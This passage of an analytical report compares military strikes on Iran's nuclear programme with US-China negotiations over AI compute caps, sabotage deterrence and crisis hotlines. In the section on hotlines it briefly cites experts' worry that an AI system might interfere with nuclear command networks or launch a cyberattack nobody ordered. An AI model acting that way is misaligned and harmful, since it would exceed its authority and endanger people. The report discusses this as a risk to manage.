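Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, in a leaked early American assessment, to as much as two years, in a later Pentagon statement. According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran has not let the IAEA into the bombed facilities since June 2025. Inspectors could no longer verify where the 60 percent uranium was. The strikes probably lengthened breakout time, but they also lengthened detection time, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence which effect on the breakout margin was larger.

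The delay settled the dispute only briefly. In late February 2026, eight months after the first attacks, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign. It became a war over more than the nuclear programme, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among those killed. The draft by Scher and colleagues rules out attacks meant to change a government, but a government under heavy bombardment would find it hard to trust that promise.

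In June 2026 the two sides signed a preliminary deal. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes it as a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war that leaves the details for later talks. The head of the IAEA said Iran's pledge not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification, as Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports.

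The two governments soon described the terms differently. On 22 June, Vice President Vance announced that Iran would invite inspectors back and called this a first step towards permanently ending its weapons programme (South China Morning Post, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*, 2026). The same day, Iran's spokesman denied in Iranian state media that it had made any new commitment (Press TV, *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026). Two days later, the IAEA still expected to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said visits would have to wait for a final deal (News Channel 5 Nashville, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026).

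That final deal has not been reached. On 7 December 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks. Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reports that he also expected Iranian expertise to make it possible to rebuild the damaged installations. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judges that the United States and Israel have so far failed to destroy the facilities and coerce Iran into negotiating away its programme.

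Force therefore had different effects at different times. Before 2018, the threat of force probably helped negotiation. After the American withdrawal, sabotage and sanctions replaced a working agreement, and Iran moved closer to a bomb. The attacks of 2025 interrupted talks and ended most of the remaining inspections. The war of 2026 did lead both governments to sign a memorandum, so force does not always prevent diplomacy. But Iran learned that access for inspectors was one of the few things it had left to trade, and by December it was still withholding that access.

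### What the Iranian case suggests about AI

An attack that destroys buildings can still miss materials and knowledge that are easy to move. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium would fit in a few vehicles, and its engineers still know how to build centrifuges. A trained AI model is far easier to move than uranium. Chips are harder to move, like the centrifuge halls, but the United States has at least several dozen large datacenters, while Iran had only three main nuclear sites.

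China also lacks the military advantage over the United States that the United States and Israel had over Iran. They could bomb Iran with little fear that it would destroy their own nuclear facilities. If China attacked American datacenters, the United States could attack Chinese datacenters in return, and both countries have nuclear weapons. That should make each more cautious than Israel was in 2025. The attacks on Iran are therefore evidence about a strong state's willingness to use force against a weak one, whereas the case for unequal compute caps depends on the side with fewer chips being able to deter the side with more.

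Iran's experience after 2018 is closer to China's problem. Iran had accepted strict limits and was complying with them when the United States, the stronger party, withdrew. Its main way of responding was to rebuild its nuclear programme, which later became the reason for attacking it. Under unequal caps, a Chinese government would want some other response ready in case the United States withdrew, such as control over the supply of replacement chips.

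## What Washington and Beijing say about parity and limits

Past treaties cannot show whether the United States and China would sign unequal limits on AI. The two governments began a new round of AI talks in 2026, and these have given them ways to warn each other but no limit on compute. Officials' statements about chips, fairness and the American lead still give some idea of the terms each side would refuse.

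### What the talks have produced

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

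Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week. *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of eight points of consensus from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes one on AI. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

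The American account lists the same dialogue and channel but refers to AI as "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term. An American official who uses the phrase may therefore mean AI in general.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would let the two governments compare how they test advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

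Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions only Xi's more general call for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. At the regional summit in the same city, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Because he objects to global rules in principle, he is far from negotiating the size of a cap.

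### What each government means by fairness

In September the two leaders agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity." The Chinese word for reciprocity, 对等 (*duìděng*), can also mean parity. Xinhua also uses it for a tariff deal in which each country would cut duties on about $30 billion of the other's goods. In that deal reciprocity means equal amounts, even though the two countries buy very different amounts from each other. If the word were applied to chips in the same way, the two countries would hold equal stocks of them.

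Chinese scholars have also defined the word more loosely. In *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), a report by the Chinese state radio station 总台环球资讯广播, Diao Daming of Renmin University says that rights and duties should balance, so that one side does not enjoy the rights while the other bears the duties. This leaves some room for unequal caps. The United States could keep more chips if it accepted heavier duties in return, such as closer inspection or a Chinese veto over new deliveries. Diao's definition would rule out an agreement that gave China both fewer chips and stricter inspections.

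Diao also thinks the two countries have a responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI development. Diao does not propose a limit on compute, though that would be one way to manage the pace. Diao made these remarks as a scholar on state radio, and they are not government policy.

The American government uses similar language, mostly about trade. The White House titled its summary of the September visit *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump praised the new Board of Trade for bringing balance to "a very lopsided relationship." In AI the imbalance favours the United States, and Trump's officials want to keep it. Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used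 in cyberattacks. Earlier in the year, he had doubted that there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

### Whether sabotage threats influence either side

Neither government has endorsed sabotage deterrence in these talks. The two Chinese accounts contain nothing about attacks on AI facilities, and the American passage on AI covers only the dialogue and the incident channel.

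That is weak evidence about what the governments privately believe, since a state has good reason to keep its means of sabotage secret. The United States has hinted that it could respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and this threat might already cover an attack on a large datacenter if Washington counted the datacenter as critical infrastructure.

Chip policy may be a better guide, because it shows what the governments will make sacrifices for. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures also cover datacenters outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. If American officials feared that China would sabotage a project that got too far ahead, they would have a reason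 to narrow the gap instead.

China is trying to build its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s for this reason, and guessed that they were many years behind. A government that relied on sabotage for its security would have less reason to build its own chips, although chips also have uses besides security.

The threat of sabotage does not seem to have made either government more relaxed about the compute gap or more willing to close it. This is weaker evidence about a dash for superintelligence, because Washington could want a large lead in ordinary AI and still be afraid to use it for a dash. The timing in November also had another possible cause, a spying scandal around Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

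A country might attack datacenters for reasons unrelated to deterring superintelligence. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. If he is right, the datacenters behind such systems could become targets in any war between the United States and China. Such an attack would come after fighting had started, but the case for unequal caps depends on a threat that is credible in peacetime.

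### The argument over the American lead

Many people in Washington think the United States should preserve its lead, as Anthropic argued in its May 2026 paper *2028*. They could accept a cap that fixed the lead in place, but would have little reason to offer China an equal stock of chips.

American officials might not like a fixed ratio either. The gap in compute has been growing, and an agreement that held it at seven to one would stop the United States from reaching ten to one. Washington would accept that limit only if it feared the race itself, for example because racing could lead to a loss of control of AI or provoke an attack. In his remarks, Bessent treats a longer lead mainly as protection.

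Others expect China to cheat, as the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, did in July 2026. This is a reason to reject any agreement, but if there has to be one, it is also a reason to set a lower cap for China, because a cheater that starts with fewer chips takes longer to break out. People who hold this view would probably also want closer inspection of China than of the United States. Diao's definition of reciprocity excludes that combination.

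Beijing could easily see a deal that fixed the American lead as containment. If China signed a cap at the present ratio, it would accept a gap that American export controls helped to create. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from China Economic Net (中国经济网), welcomes the new dialogue but warns that barriers to technology and trade raise the cost of innovation and hold back both countries' AI industries. The commentary does not discuss compute caps, so the objection to a fixed ratio is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

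Beijing has made a similar objection to nuclear limits. For years it refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that they should first cut their much larger arsenals. By the same reasoning, the country with seven times the chips should reduce its stock before asking the other to accept a limit. China could already retaliate with nuclear weapons when it took this position, but that did not make it willing to sign unequal terms with stronger rivals. The parallel is imperfect because China was free to build more warheads while it stayed out.

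Sabotage does not address the complaint about containment, because it would not supply Chinese companies with chips. A better offer might be unequal caps, with China's set well above its present stock and a right to buy enough American chips to reach it. For example, if the United States holds 70 units of compute and China holds 10, caps of 70 and 30 would let China triple its stock. American negotiators would have to relax export controls to make that offer, but their government tightened them in November. Chinese leaders might also decline to depend on chips that Washington could stop selling.

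An enforced tie would favour the side that is behind, because that side would be giving up a race it would probably lose. The AI 2040 team expects China to accept a tie for this reason. The United States, however, would be giving up a race it expects to win. If fear of sabotage has made Washington more willing to accept a tie, American officials have not yet said so in public.

### Hotlines and rules for AI crises

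The measures under discussion address a different danger from MAIM. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They are not arms control, because they don't restrain AI development, change the balance of AI power, or include verification or enforcement.

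American and Chinese experts have proposed going further. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a dialogue on AI and national security. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, published recommendations shortly before the September summit. They worried that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyberattack nobody had ordered, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

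| Measure | Status | Effect on sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 | Does not forbid it, but could prevent some false alarms |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Agreed in principle in September 2026 | The same |
| Human involvement in major military action that uses AI | Agreed in November 2026, according to Bessent | Rules out only attacks that AI launches by itself |
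| Only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or important infrastructure | Proposed by Sisson | Allows attacks that humans order |
| Protection for energy, finance and healthcare | Proposed by Jiang | Might forbid attacks that cut a datacenter's power or disrupt banks and hospitals |

Most of these rules would allow a government to order the sabotage of a rival's datacenter. But the agreement on human involvement that Bessent describes would rule out the automatic bombing that Davidson suggests as a way to make threats credible.

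Jiang's list of protected infrastructure could matter more, because if negotiators added AI datacenters to it, both governments would be promising not to carry out the threat MAIM depends on. China would then have a stronger reason to ask for equal caps. If negotiators left datacenters off the list, they would still have to decide how to treat one that trains advanced AI and also hosts hospital records.

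Hotlines would be useful with or without sabotage threats. A government whose AI had behaved strangely could explain that it was an accident, or that it was still investigating, before its rival retaliated. But hotlines don't help if the other side won't answer, and in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials refused their American counterparts' calls. The political scientist Carla Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days or longer. Even the 36 hours that Scher and colleagues allow for acknowledging a complaint might be too short for Beijing as it works now.

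The two governments also organise this work differently. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. The United States divides responsibility for AI among several agencies, and the Treasury secretary has led the talks. Negotiating compute caps would require people who know how to write and verify arms agreements, and those people are not yet in charge on the American side.

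### Which position this evidence favours

The 2026 statements slightly support the view that an agreement must hold without sabotage threats. Beijing asks for balanced rights and duties, and the steps both governments have accepted rely on communication and human control. Neither has suggested in these talks that its ability to attack the other's datacenters would make up for an unequal limit. The two governments seem especially unlikely to write mutual vulnerability into an agreement while Washington is trying to stop Chinese companies from even renting advanced chips abroad.

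The support is slight because hotlines are compatible with every position, and summit statements would probably look much the same if both governments were quietly preparing to sabotage each other. The lack of talks on equal caps also fits the prediction that threats replace negotiated equality, but officials have given simpler reasons for it. Washington believes it is ahead and wants to stay there, and Trump opposes global limits on AI, equal or not.
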